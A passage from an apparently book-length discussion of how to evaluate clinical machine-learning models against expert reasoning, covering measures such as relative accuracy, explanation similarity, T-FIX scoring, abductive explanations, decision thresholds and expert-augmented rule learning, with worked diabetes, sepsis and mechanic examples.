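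Reading time is harder to interpret outside a controlled experiment. Bergomi and colleagues timed two clinicians, and one of them spent longer on the patient's data, before turning to the explanations, when the model had got the case wrong. A long reading time may therefore reflect a hard case or a careful reader rather than a confusing explanation.

### Counting violated constraints

Measures of logic are easier to compare when they score the same model. Consider a tree with one question, which predicts diabetes if a person's blood glucose is at least 126 milligrams per deciliter and predicts no diabetes otherwise. As the expert standard, we can use two rules based on public health guidelines, which appear in Sirocchi, Suffian and colleagues (2024), *Evaluating Machine Learning Models against Clinical Protocols for Enhanced Interpretability*:

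1. A person with a body mass index (BMI) of at least 30 and glucose of at least 126 has a high risk of diabetes.
2. A person with a BMI of at most 25 and glucose of at most 100 is probably healthy.

The tree ignores BMI, and a good measure of logic should detect this.

The simplest measure is the number of constraints a model violates. In a readable model, an expert can count the backward conditions, such as the four in the dementia rules. In an opaque model, a program can vary one input at a time for a sample of patients and count how often the prediction moves the wrong way. The neurologists who rated the dementia rules were less willing to follow lists with more backward conditions, so this count reflects something experts care about.

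Like the one-test tree for sepsis, the glucose tree violates no constraints, and its verdicts agree with both guideline rules. A constraint such as "BMI must affect the verdict for at least some patients" would catch the omission of BMI. But the expert writing the constraints would then have to anticipate what a model might leave out, which is harder than saying in which direction each finding should shift the verdict.

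### Comparing a model with a guideline

Sirocchi and colleagues propose two measures. The first, relative accuracy, is meant for a hospital that already follows a guideline and doesn't want a new model to make mistakes that the guideline would have avoided:

$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{\text{patients whom the guideline and the model both classify correctly}}{\text{patients whom the guideline classifies correctly}}$$

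They tried it on the records of 768 women from the Pima, a Native American people with a high rate of diabetes. They trained one neural network on the data alone. In training a second, they multiplied the penalty for an error by 2.5 for patients the guideline classified correctly.

| | Data only | Data and guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.762 | 0.765 |
| Share of diabetes cases found | 0.599 | 0.689 |
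| Share of diabetes predictions that were right | 0.684 | 0.657 |
| Relative accuracy | 0.903 | 0.965 |

The two networks were about equally accurate, but the one trained with the guideline made fewer errors on patients the guideline got right. This is not surprising, because the extra penalty applied to the same kind of patients that relative accuracy counts.

The glucose tree has a relative accuracy of 1, higher than either network's. The guideline gives a verdict only when BMI and glucose indicate the same one, and the tree matches it in all those cases. A tree that tested only BMI, with a cutoff of 30, would also score 1. Relative accuracy compares only verdicts, so two models that test entirely different features can both score 1.

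The other measure, explanation similarity, does compare reasons:

1. Write each model as a set of rules. For a neural network, train a decision tree to imitate it and take the rules from the tree.
2. Collect all the thresholds in the rule sets under comparison, and divide each input's range into intervals at those points.
3. Turn every rule into a row of 1s and 0s, with one entry per interval. The entry is 1 if the rule allows values in that interval. If a rule doesn't mention an input, all of that input's intervals get a 1.
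4. For each patient, find the rule that applies in each set and compare the two rows.
5. Average the results over all patients for whom every rule set gives a verdict.

For a patient with a BMI of 35 and glucose of 150, the rows are:

| | BMI below 25 | BMI 25–30 | BMI above 30 | Glucose below 100 | Glucose 100–126 | Glucose above 126 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guideline | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
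| Glucose tree | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Four of the six entries match, so the similarity is 0.67. For a patient with a BMI of 22 and glucose of 90, three entries match and the similarity is 0.5. The tree's average must lie between the two, so this measure does penalize it for ignoring BMI. Sirocchi and colleagues also tried three other formulas for comparing rows, but they prefer the share of matching entries because it gives equal weight to conditions that rule values out and conditions that allow them.

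But the rows don't include the prediction, so a tree that predicted diabetes when glucose was *below* 126 would have the same rows as the original tree, and therefore the same similarity, even though its relative accuracy would be 0. Sirocchi and colleagues guard against this by repeating their comparison on only the patients whom all the models classify correctly.

The score also depends on which other models are in the comparison. If one of them divides BMI at 40 as well, there are seven intervals instead of six, and the glucose tree's similarity for the first patient rises from 4/6 to 5/7 (0.71), though the tree hasn't changed. Scores from different comparisons therefore should not be compared directly.

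In the diabetes study, the network trained with the guideline had the higher similarity by all four formulas, at every imitation tree size from two rules to twelve. The imitation trees matched their networks' predictions more than 85% of the time. But the comparison describes the imitation trees, not the networks themselves, so it calls for the same caution as ProPublica's approximation of COMPAS.

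The written standard can also be questionable. Doctors use 126 as the glucose cutoff for fasting patients, but these records give glucose two hours after a sugary drink, when the usual threshold for concern is 140. A model that used 140 would probably be closer to a specialist's reasoning, yet it would lose points for differing from the guideline.

### Scoring the claims in an explanation

T-FIX, a benchmark from Havaldar and colleagues, scores language models' written explanations using expert criteria, a list of the evidence and inferences that experts consider relevant to a task. One criterion for sepsis is that being over 65 makes rapid progression more likely. A language model used published research to draft the lists for seven tasks. Ten experts in medicine, cosmology and psychology then revised them, leaving about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. The experts may have accepted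 some criteria that they would not have thought to include themselves.

Another language model then scores each explanation in four stages:

1. It divides the explanation into separate claims and merges any that repeat each other.
2. It rejects claims that have no basis in the patient's data or don't help to explain the prediction. About 77% of claims pass.
3. It groups the remaining claims by criterion and gives each group 1 if the claims match the criterion completely, 0.5 if they match partially and 0 if they don't match.
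4. It gives each claim the highest score of any group it belongs to, and averages over all the claims.

In symbols, if an explanation makes $n$ claims and $A(k)$ is the score for criterion $k$, then

$$\text{T-FIX score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \in K_i} A(k)$$

where $K_i$ is the set of criteria to which claim $i$ is relevant. Rejected claims and claims that fit no criterion count as 0.

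To check the scoring, six doctoral students in machine learning, trained by the experts, annotated 35 explanations containing 295 claims. Their agreement with the automatic results was moderate to substantial. The experts also reviewed 10 to 20 examples for each task and mostly agreed with the scores, though the medical tasks needed extra rounds of corrections to the instructions. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that the annotated sample was small, with only five explanations per task.

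They then scored six language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 100 examples per task. Average scores for sepsis ranged from 0.30 to 0.56, depending on the model and its instructions, while scores for recognizing emotions ranged from 0.66 to 0.92. The researchers found no consistent relationship between a model's score and its accuracy, so a hospital can't assume that the most accurate model gives the most expert-like reasons, or the reverse.

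T-FIX has a weakness that matters for one-test models. It averages over the claims that an explanation makes, so it doesn't penalize an explanation for what it leaves out. Suppose two models predict sepsis for the same patient, and six expert criteria apply:

| Claim | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lactate is 3.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temperature is 102°F | – | 1 |
| Heart rate is 118 | – | 1 |
| Blood pressure is "a bit low" | – | 0.5 |
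| The patient looks distressed (not in the record) | – | 0 |
| **T-FIX score** | **1.00** | **0.70** |

Model 1 gets full marks for a single claim that experts approve of. Model 2 gives a physician much more to go on but loses points for one vague claim and one unsupported one. To see the difference, we also need a measure of coverage:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} A(k)$$

Here $m$ is the number of criteria that apply to the patient, because an explanation for a 37-year-old shouldn't lose points for not mentioning old age. A criterion that the explanation never mentions scores 0. Model 1 covers one of six criteria, so it scores 0.17. Model 2 covers lactate and SIRS completely and low blood pressure partially, so it scores 2.5 out of six, or 0.42.

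FIX, the earlier benchmark on which T-FIX is based, did reward coverage. It scored groups of input features instead of text and averaged over all the features in the input, so a feature that no group included lowered the score. T-FIX lost this property because it averages over claims instead. Havaldar and colleagues separately analyze coverage by measuring how evenly a model's explanations draw on the criteria across a whole dataset. They found that a single explanation typically uses only three to five criteria, and that models repeatedly used the same few in the surgery and heart tasks. However, this dataset-level analysis can't show that a particular explanation is too narrow.

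Coverage is also less sensitive to how experts word their list. If an explanation of the glucose tree's prediction cites only high glucose, its T-FIX score is 1 when the experts list high glucose and high BMI as separate criteria, but probably 0.5 when they combine them into one. Its coverage is 0.5 either way.

### Finding which results settle a verdict

The measures so far compare rules or sentences. An abductive explanation instead shows which of a patient's findings are enough to settle the model's verdict. *Logic-Based Explainability* gives a formal definition. For a model $f$ and a patient $v$, a set $S$ of inputs is sufficient if

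$$f(x) = f(v) \quad \text{for every possible patient } x \text{ who matches } v \text{ on } S$$

The set is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and removing any finding would make it insufficient. One patient may have several such sets, and they may differ in size.

A program can find a minimal set of findings that guarantees the verdict by starting with all the findings and trying to drop them one at a time. If the verdict can change once a finding is free to vary, the program keeps that finding. Otherwise it drops the finding for good.

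In the hospital example, the majority-vote tree checks all three tests and predicts "ill" for a patient who is negative on test A but positive on B and C. The prediction would be the same if A were positive, so the program drops A. It keeps B and C because, with A negative, the prediction would change if either were negative. The path through the tree therefore includes a test that isn't needed for the prediction. A physician who read the path might think the negative result on A had counted toward illness.

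Charts of feature scores can mislead in a similar way. *Logic-Based Explainability* gives the example of a small decision tree with three inputs, where the value of one input is enough to determine the output for the case in question. That input gets a SHAP score of exactly 0, while the two inputs that make no difference get −0.06 and −0.25. This can happen because SHAP divides the difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, which is a different task from finding the inputs that determine the prediction. SHAP alone is therefore not a reliable way to tell whether a model needed a particular symptom.

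Sonna and Grastien (2026), in *Bridging AI and Clinical Reasoning*, use abductive explanations to check for critical symptoms, meaning findings that are enough for a clinician to make a diagnosis. For each patient who has the critical symptoms and receives the diagnosis from the model, they look for an abductive explanation that omits those symptoms. If one exists, the model could have reached the same diagnosis without them, and the case counts as misaligned. They also propose a more lenient standard, which requires at least one of a patient's abductive explanations to contain the critical symptoms.

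This procedure can miss a misaligned case, as the glucose tree shows. Suppose the critical findings for diabetes are a BMI of at least 30 and glucose of at least 126. The tree's only abductive explanation is the glucose result, so it fails both the strict and the lenient standard, which require an explanation to contain all the critical findings. But Sonna and Grastien's algorithm removes all the critical findings at once and checks whether the remaining findings could determine the verdict. They can't without glucose, so the algorithm counts the case as aligned. Removing the critical findings one at a time would fix this, because the verdict stays the same when only BMI varies.

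Sonna and Grastien's results deserve less weight than their method. They took the critical symptoms from the training data rather than from clinicians, looking for combinations of features that always came with a positive diagnosis, and they warn that such combinations need careful validation. In the breast cancer data, they found a combination of few indentations in the cell nuclei and a low texture value. They count 357 positive cases, but 357 is the number of *benign* tumors in that dataset, so the labels were probably reversed. The "critical symptoms" of cancer are therefore more likely signs that a lump is harmless, an error a specialist would probably have noticed.

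Abductive explanations are quick to compute for decision trees but hard to compute for large neural networks. They can also be too long for a person to take in. Because the guarantee has to hold for every combination of findings, an explanation may include some findings only to rule out combinations that never occur in patients, unless someone tells the program which combinations are impossible.

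### Why a combined score is a poor measure

*A Comparative Framework for Evaluating Foundation Models on Tabular Data* calculates a single interpretability score as a weighted sum of marks for logic, transparency, faithfulness and whether similar patients get similar explanations. A user can't learn more by looking at the marks separately, because all four are always equal. The researchers scored the models from published descriptions, without testing them on patients. Each mark starts at 10 points and loses one if the model lacks explainability tools. A model without such tools therefore gets 9 on all four marks, while a model with them gets 10, including for agreement with clinicians, even if its tools would show that it relies on irrelevant features.

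In the framework's ranking for iron deficiency, seven of the eight leading models score 90% for interpretability and the eighth scores 100%. These scores don't show whether any of the models takes ferritin into account. The paper states this limitation and describes the scores as estimates that can't replace direct measurement.

Even with real measurements, a hospital that needs a single decision would do better to set a minimum for each criterion and reject any model that falls below either one.

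### A two-part rating form

A form for judging a model could keep the two criteria apart like this:

| Part | Task for the rater | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | Predict the model's output for ten new cases, five of which experts would decide differently | Number correct in each group of five; time taken |
| | Say whether the output would change if one finding changed | Number correct |
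| | Rate how difficult the model was to use | 1 (very easy) to 5 (very hard) |
| **Logic** | Mark each expert criterion that applies as fully used, partly used or not used | Coverage |
| | Mark each of the model's conditions as reasonable, backward or without a clear reason | Number of each |
| | Say whether the tests come in an order you could follow in practice | Yes or no, with the reason |

The people who will use the model should complete the interpretability part, and specialists should complete the logic part. For example, if nurses will use a model for heart failure, cardiologists can judge its logic, but their success at simulating it is weak evidence that nurses can. The specialists should agree on the criteria before they see the model, so that the tests it uses don't influence their choice.

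At least two specialists should rate each explanation independently, as in *Auditing frontier general-purpose large language models in biomedical tasks*. In that study, four medical experts, in two groups, rated the explanations that GPT-5 and GPT-4o gave for wrong answers. Two experts rated each explanation separately, without knowing which model had written it.

For judgments in categories, such as "reasonable" or "backward", the usual check is Cohen's kappa:

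$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which the raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each uses each category. Suppose two cardiologists judge 100 conditions. Both call 85 of them reasonable and three backward, and each calls another six backward that the other accepts. They agree on 88% of the conditions. But each accepts 91%, so they would agree by chance on 0.91² + 0.09², or about 84%, and kappa is only 0.27. The two agree on most of the reasonable conditions but seldom on which ones are backward, which is what the form is meant to find.

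For numerical ratings, the audit of GPT-5 and GPT-4o used an intraclass correlation, which compares how much ratings vary between items with how much they vary between raters. The version it used ignores constant differences between raters. For example, the two neurologists who judged the dementia rules differed by about three points on average, but this alone would not have lowered the correlation. Ignoring such a difference is acceptable for ranking models but not for applying a fixed pass mark, which a model might reach with one rater and miss with the other. This version also measures the reliability of the raters' average, which is higher than that of a single rater. If a single rater's reliability is 0.5, the average of two raters has a reliability of 0.67, so a hospital that plans to use only one specialist should report the single-rater figure.

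If agreement is low, the specialists can discuss the items they rated differently, reword any unclear criteria, and rate a new set of cases. If they still disagree because they reason differently, a separate logic score for each is better than an average, which wouldn't represent either specialist's judgment. T-FIX allows this by letting users replace one expert's criteria with another's.

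## Is expert reasoning the right standard?

Scoring a model on logic assumes that experts reason well enough to be worth matching. That is open to doubt, since experts disagree with one another and simple formulas often predict better than they do. A model that copied expert reasoning exactly would also copy its mistakes. Experts are still useful as a check, because they often disagree with a model for a specific reason, which may be a fault in the model, the data or their own beliefs.

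### Experts may use few findings themselves

Researchers can study what evidence experts use without asking them to report it. They describe many cases to an expert using the same few findings, or cues, and record the expert's judgment on each case. Then they find the weighted sum of cues that best fits those judgments. A cue with a weight near zero had little influence, even if the expert believes it mattered.

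According to *Data integration in legal evaluations* (Faust, 1989), simple weighted sums can usually reproduce clinicians' judgments, even though clinicians often say those judgments depend on complex patterns. People have trouble recognizing patterns among even two or three variables, and more information does not necessarily make them more accurate.

A formula built from an expert's judgments can outperform the expert, probably because it applies the same weights every time. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* lists results from many studies. In one, nine nuclear medicine physicians estimated the probability of coronary artery disease from five cues. The formulas' correlation with the patients' angiograms was 0.07 higher than the physicians'. In another, 40 general practitioners decided whether to prescribe an antidepressant, but the formulas did worse than the doctors by 0.05.

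These studies don't show how many findings a physician uses at the bedside, because the researchers chose the cues, usually about a dozen or fewer. Also, even if a sum reproduces a physician's judgments, the physician may have reached them in a different way.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and others argue that relying on a few cues is often a good way to decide. They favor fast-and-frugal trees. *Risk Assessment in Peacekeeping* explains that these trees consist of a small number of questions in a fixed order, with a verdict possible after each one. *The power of simplicity* describes an example from a Michigan hospital, where doctors sent about 90% of patients with chest pain to the coronary care unit although only about 25% needed it. The hospital first tried a chart of some 50 probabilities and a pocket calculator. This improved the decisions, but the physicians disliked using a tool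 they didn't understand. The researchers Green and Mehr then designed a tree with three questions, about a change in the electrocardiogram, whether chest pain was the main complaint, and other factors.

*Forecasting Postoperative Delirium in Older Adult Patients with Fast-and-Frugal Decision Trees* presents a decision tree that used an average of 1.8 cues per patient. The tree flagged 84% of the patients who became delirious after surgery, but also 54% of those who did not. It classified more than half of the patients from the first cue alone, their score on the Charlson index. That index adds up points for a patient's other illnesses, so a single cue can contain a lot of evidence. A later cue is the anesthesiologist's overall rating of the patient's health, which is itself an expert judgment.

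So experts may well use few cues for any one patient, but they can use different cues for different patients, whereas a one-test tree uses the same one for everybody. The finding is a bigger problem for measuring logic, because if experts list ten criteria but normally use only three to decide, a coverage score will penalize a model that reasons as they do in practice.

### Simple formulas often beat experts

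In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared clinicians' predictions with those of a statistical formula. The formula did at least as well in every one. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 such studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, and formulas almost always equaled or beat human judgment. Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, put the average advantage at about 10%, but formulas did substantially better in only 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

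The studies in which formulas predict better than specialists mostly compare ways of *combining* evidence. Somebody still has to decide which evidence to collect and in which direction it should count. Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 how much those decisions matter. Even formulas with randomly chosen weights predicted well, provided that each weight had the right sign. A specialist who can't calculate a probability reliably may still know that forgetting the date is a symptom of dementia, so it may be reasonable to mark a formula down for reasoning differently, even if it predicts better.

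The formulas in this research also typically add up several variables. They are closer to the naive Bayes method that the Ljubljana physicians liked than to a one-test tree.

### Experts disagree with each other

A standard based on experts is hard to apply if they disagree. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, asked motorcycle mechanics in what order they would check an engine's parts for a fault. They compared each mechanic's order with the one that would be fastest according to the mechanic's own estimates of how long each check takes and how likely each fault is.

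If exactly one part is faulty and each check gives a certain answer, the fastest order is easy to find. Suppose part $j$ comes just before part $k$, with checking times $c_j$ and $c_k$ and fault probabilities $p_j$ and $p_k$. Swapping them changes the expected time by

$$c_k p_j - c_j p_k$$

The swap therefore saves time whenever $c_j/p_j$ is greater than $c_k/p_k$. A mechanic should start with the part that has the lowest ratio of time to probability and work upward. For an engine that idled badly, one mechanic's estimates gave this result:

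| Possible fault | Minutes to check | Probability | Mechanic's order | Fastest order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle speed needs adjusting | 15 | 0.263 | 1 | 2 |
| Clogged speed jet | 30 | 0.105 | 2 | 3 |
| Air leak | 15 | 0.526 | 3 | 1 |
| Too much fuel from the accelerating pump | 30 | 0.105 | 4 | 4 |
| **Expected minutes** | | | **50** | **32** |

Across five symptoms and two mechanics, the calculated order saved an average of 14%. Kalagnanam and Henrion then showed both mechanics the results. The mechanic whose estimates appear in the table was surprised but agreed that the new order was better. The other preferred to follow the causal path through the engine and rejected the new order, even though it would have cut the expected time for one symptom from 18.5 minutes to 9.

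A model that used the fastest order would match one expert's reasoning but not the other's. The second mechanic's choice may have been reasonable, since a causal order could be easier to remember or to explain to a customer, and the formula counts only minutes. Kalagnanam and Henrion also suspect that mechanics might order their checks to earn more money. It is therefore worth asking experts what they are trying to achieve before treating their order as the standard.

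The mechanics' probability estimates differed so much that they didn't even rank the faults in the same order. Kalagnanam and Henrion suggest that mechanics at dealerships see newer motorcycles than mechanics at independent garages do. Both groups could be right about the motorcycles they repair. A specialist at a referral hospital and a family doctor likewise see different patients with the same symptom, so a hospital should choose experts who know the kind of patients the model will assess.

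Disagreement among specialists also limits the conclusions that a low logic score can support. If they are divided about the order of two tests, a model's order is not a fault. But a model that treats asthma as protective needs an explanation if nearly all specialists think asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

### What experts say may differ from what they do

Kalagnanam and Henrion interviewed a third mechanic, who refused to give any rules. The mechanic claimed to find the fault by looking and listening, but could say only that the method came from long experience. Other experts may give rules that don't describe their decisions very well.

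In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) tested this with nine experts who had scored business proposals for qualities such as innovativeness and market size. The experts filled in a questionnaire about their background, criteria for each score, and reasoning on some examples. The researchers then adjusted a small language model to predict each expert's scores, using different parts of the questionnaire.

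When Lin and colleagues added an expert's stated criteria to the background information, the model's accuracy fell for seven experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. On average, it fell by about 3 percentage points. When they included the experts' reasoning as well, accuracy was about 5 points lower than with background alone. The researchers suggest that much of the experts' knowledge is hard to put into words. The experts wrote down their criteria after scoring the proposals, so they may have been rationalizing earlier decisions.

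The method could be partly at fault, since it makes small changes inside the language model and may not handle long descriptions well. With background alone, the model predicted the exact score only 20% to 39% of the time. Judging the market for an invention is also more subjective than diagnosing sepsis. Lin and colleagues found that experts' scores were easier to predict when those scores depended directly on the proposal's content.

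Still, the study is a reason not to rely only on lists that experts write from memory. Researchers can also ask experts to judge particular cases or rules, as Pazzani and colleagues did with the neurologists.

### Clinicians may care more about accuracy

Clinicians might not mind how a model reasons if it is usually right. In *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units and showed them a tool that warns up to eight hours ahead that a patient may deteriorate. Two explanation methods gave different reasons for the same correct warning, or ranked the reasons differently.

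This didn't bother most participants. Six of the 14 said they trusted accurate predictions more than accurate explanations. One senior nurse would take a warning seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because staff would examine the patient anyway.

But 12 of the 14 said they trust a tool more when it fits their own understanding of the patient. The two views are compatible, because a clinician may act on a poorly explained warning today and still lose confidence in a tool that keeps giving strange reasons. The researchers also chose only cases in which the warning was right, so participants never saw an odd explanation for a wrong warning.

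Rahman and colleagues conclude that explanations matter most when a tool is new, and less once clinicians have seen it perform well. A good record is strong evidence, but it becomes weaker when the patients, equipment or treatments change, which is when clinicians may most need to know what the tool relies on.

### Models now outperform physicians on some tasks

Earlier comparisons involved simple formulas, but language models now compete with physicians at diagnosis. *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (Narang, 2026) reports on a study led by researchers at Harvard and Stanford. They gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, the records of 76 emergency patients at a Boston hospital. Two doctors scored the diagnoses without knowing which came from the model. The model matched or beat the attending physicians at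 every stage, and its lead was largest at triage, when the least information was available.

In October 2026, *Science* published a study of a Microsoft tool that orders tests one at a time. The tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). International Business Times UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* (2026) adds that, in a simulation, it chose tests with a lower estimated cost. The tool borrows a good deal from medical practice, and Revell (2026) explains in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* that it simulates a panel of clinical experts.

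Results like these show that a model can be better than the people who set its standard. A low score for logic might then mean that the model has found something experts have missed, or that it has made another mistake like the asthma rule. Accuracy on similar patients can't distinguish the two.

A model can also diagnose well without doing everything an expert does. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) tested 32 language models on 20 difficult blood cancer cases, letting them request one piece of information at a time. They averaged 66.6% for diagnosis but only 43.6% for weighing alternative diagnoses. Scores for diagnosis and reasoning were close in *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis*, but the models in that study had to justify their chosen diagnoses, which is probably easier than explaining why other diseases are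 less likely.

The choice of grader can affect such scores too. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) found that leading language models often disagree with physicians, and with each other, when grading clinical answers. A model fine-tuned on a small number of physicians' gradings agreed with physicians much more closely.

Physicians also do things that these tests don't measure. Adam Rodman, one of the researchers on the emergency study, told Narang that models are good at using information a physician has gathered but can't examine a patient or notice hesitation in someone's voice.

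### When one test is enough

Experts sometimes stop after one test. A physician has little reason to order a second test if no result could change the treatment, so a decision tree that stops after the same test can be logical.

The usual way to decide this comes from Pauker and Kassirer's *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980). A physician should treat a patient if the probability of disease is above a threshold, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write as

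$$P_t = \frac{1}{1 + \text{benefit}/\text{harm}}$$

The benefit of treatment is how much better off it leaves an ill patient, and the harm is how much worse off it leaves a well one. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives two examples. Malaria can kill quickly, so doctors may treat it even when it isn't very probable, but they want to be almost certain of the diagnosis before starting chemotherapy.

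In the hospital example, test B changes the probability of illness for a patient who is positive on A from 90% to either 97% or 69%. Whether that matters depends on the treatment:

| Harm compared with benefit | Threshold | A positive, B not done (90%) | A and B positive (97%) | A positive, B negative (69%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 50% | Treat | Treat | Treat |
| 4 times as great | 80% | Treat | Treat | Don't treat |
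| 19 times as great | 95% | Don't treat | Treat | Don't treat |

If harm and benefit are equal, B alone can't change the decision. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* describes a real case of this kind. A man with typical angina, chest pain that exertion reliably brings on, has a 90% probability of coronary artery disease. A positive exercise test would raise this to 98%, and a negative one would lower it to 76%. Most physicians would treat him even if the probability were well below 76%, so many would consider the test unnecessary.

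Pauker and Kassirer also calculated when a test is worth doing. If the probability of disease is below a lower threshold, the physician should neither test nor treat, and if it is above an upper one, the physician should treat without testing. For test B, the thresholds are 20% and 80% if the test carries no risk or expense and the harm of treatment equals its benefit. A patient who is positive on A has a 90% probability of disease, which is above the upper threshold, and so doesn't need B.

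Like a greedy tree, though, this calculation can miss the value of combining tests if the physician considers only one at a time. Negative results on both B and C would reduce the probability from 90% to 36%. If we treat the pair as a single test, its upper threshold is 94%, so the same patient should have both tests.

With all three results, the probability of illness ranges from 36% to 99% for patients who test positive on A, and from 1% to 64% for those who test negative. These ranges overlap, so B and C would affect somebody's treatment at any threshold between 1% and 99%. Suppose every patient has test B, and those for whom A and B disagree also have test C. That takes 2,520 extra tests for 2,000 patients and prevents 56 wrong diagnoses, or one for every 45 tests. A hospital might find this worthwhile if B and C are cheap blood tests, but not if they are biopsies.

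Patients' preferences matter as well. Djulbegovic and colleagues calculate the threshold as

$$P_t = \frac{\text{weight of harm} \times \text{risk of harm}}{\text{relative risk reduction} \times \text{risk if untreated}}$$

Suppose a treatment halves a 20% risk of serious complications but has a 4% chance of causing serious bleeding. A patient who considers the two equally bad has a threshold of 0.04 / (0.5 × 0.2), or 40%, and one who considers bleeding twice as bad has a threshold of 80%. If both are positive on A and negative on B, the first should accept treatment and the second should decline it. A tree that uses only A would produce the same recommendation for both.

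Djulbegovic and colleagues note that calculated thresholds often differ from the ones physicians use. Before accepting a one-test tree, a hospital should therefore ask its physicians whether they would treat patients differently at 69% and 97%.

### Other tests as a safeguard

Suppose a second hospital uses older equipment, and test A detects only 60% of ill patients there instead of 90%. The tree that uses only A would diagnose 75% of patients correctly instead of 90%. The rule that uses all three tests, with the same weights as before, would fall only from 92.8% to 88%, because B and C together would outweigh many of A's wrong results.

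Using more tests also means that more tests can go wrong:

| Change at the new hospital | Test A alone | All three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 92.8% |
| A detects 60% of ill patients instead of 90% | 75% | 88.0% |
| B detects 50% instead of 80% | 90% | 88.9% |
| A, B and C all detect 30 points fewer | 75% | 73.9% |

If only B gets worse, the one-test tree does slightly better than the three-test rule. But when any single test loses 30 points, the three-test rule stays at 88% or above, while the one-test tree can fall to 75%.

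The safeguard fails if all the tests get worse together. *The Use of Diagnostic Tests* points out that a test may be less sensitive early in a disease, so this could happen at a clinic that sees patients earlier in their illness. The safeguard works best when the tests have different weaknesses.

Using several tests can also reveal that something has changed. At the second hospital, the share of patients who are negative on A but positive on B and C would rise from 5% to about 15%. Staff could notice this without knowing who was ill, and then check the equipment. With only A, they would see the share of positive results fall from 50% to 35%, which could also mean that fewer patients had the disease.

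### What disagreement can reveal

In *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019) used experts to look for faults without assuming the experts were right. The researchers started with the records of 24,508 intensive care patients in Boston. A program grew many small decision trees, turned their branches into rules, and kept the 126 most useful for predicting death in the hospital. Each rule described a group of patients, such as those under 74 with a certain level of consciousness and certain blood results.

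Fifteen clinicians then rated whether each group had a higher or lower risk of death than patients in general, without seeing how many in the group had died. Rating all the rules took them 41 minutes on average, far less time than reviewing thousands of patients would take. The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and again by the actual death rates, then investigated the rules whose two rankings differed most.

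Some of the differences came from faults in the data:

- **Coma scores.** The clinicians expected more deaths among some patients with very low scores on a scale of consciousness. The hospital had given the lowest score to every patient with a breathing tube, because staff couldn't assess their responses. Among patients with a score below 8, 28% of those without a tube died, compared with 19% of patients with one.
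- **Blood oxygen.** The clinicians expected fewer deaths among patients with a good oxygen ratio. More than half of all patients had no measurement, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average. Most patients with a value just above that average had a breathing tube, and 13% of them died. Among patients without a tube whose ratio was equally good, only 4.6% died.

In other cases, the clinicians seem to have been wrong. They overestimated the danger of being over 80 for patients who were otherwise fairly stable, and underestimated the danger of high blood urea nitrogen and of high bilirubin, which can indicate liver trouble.

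The oxygen ratio was the most important variable for both the clinicians and a random forest trained on the records. The clinicians were thinking about the patient's lungs, while the random forest was using the ratio to identify patients who had a breathing tube. Comparing their lists of important features would have suggested that they reasoned alike. A measure of logic therefore has to account for why a feature matters as well as whether a model uses it.

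The researchers also tried removing the rules on which clinicians' judgments differed most from the data. This did not improve predictions for patients from the same records, but it did improve them after the database's managers had recoded some of the variables, and for new patients treated in the following four years. Models without those rules also needed only about 400 patients, instead of 800, to reach their best performance. An ordinary test on held-out patients from the same records would not have shown these advantages.

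However, the predictions got worse when the researchers kept only the 53 rules that agreed most closely with the clinicians, so complete agreement was not the best target.

Gennatas and colleagues also propose a version that penalizes rules instead of removing them. One possible penalty for a rule is

$$\frac{|\text{clinicians' rank} - \text{data's rank}|}{\text{spread of the clinicians' ratings}}$$

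A rule gets a large penalty if the clinicians agree that the data look wrong, and a smaller one if they are divided. A separate setting controls how much all these penalties count. Gennatas and colleagues warn that researchers can't choose this setting well by testing on patients from the original records, because the same misleading patterns would appear there and ignoring the clinicians would seem to work best. Researchers need to test on patients from another period or, better, another hospital.

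## How can a model be made to satisfy both criteria?

Gennatas and colleagues applied clinicians' judgments to rules that a program had already learned. Developers can also restrict what the program may learn, or ask experts to pick one of several finished models that predict about equally well. Some recent systems have a language model propose rules or tests, then check the proposals on data. Few of these methods improve a model equally on both criteria.

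### Constraints during learning

To enforce a monotonicity constraint on an input, the learning program rejects any split on that input that would move the prediction the wrong way, and it limits the predicted values further down the tree so that later splits can't undo the order. This guarantees that if two patients differ only in that input, the one with the worse value never gets the better prediction. The constraint helps the model meet the logic criterion but does little for interpretability, since the finished model may still combine hundreds of trees.

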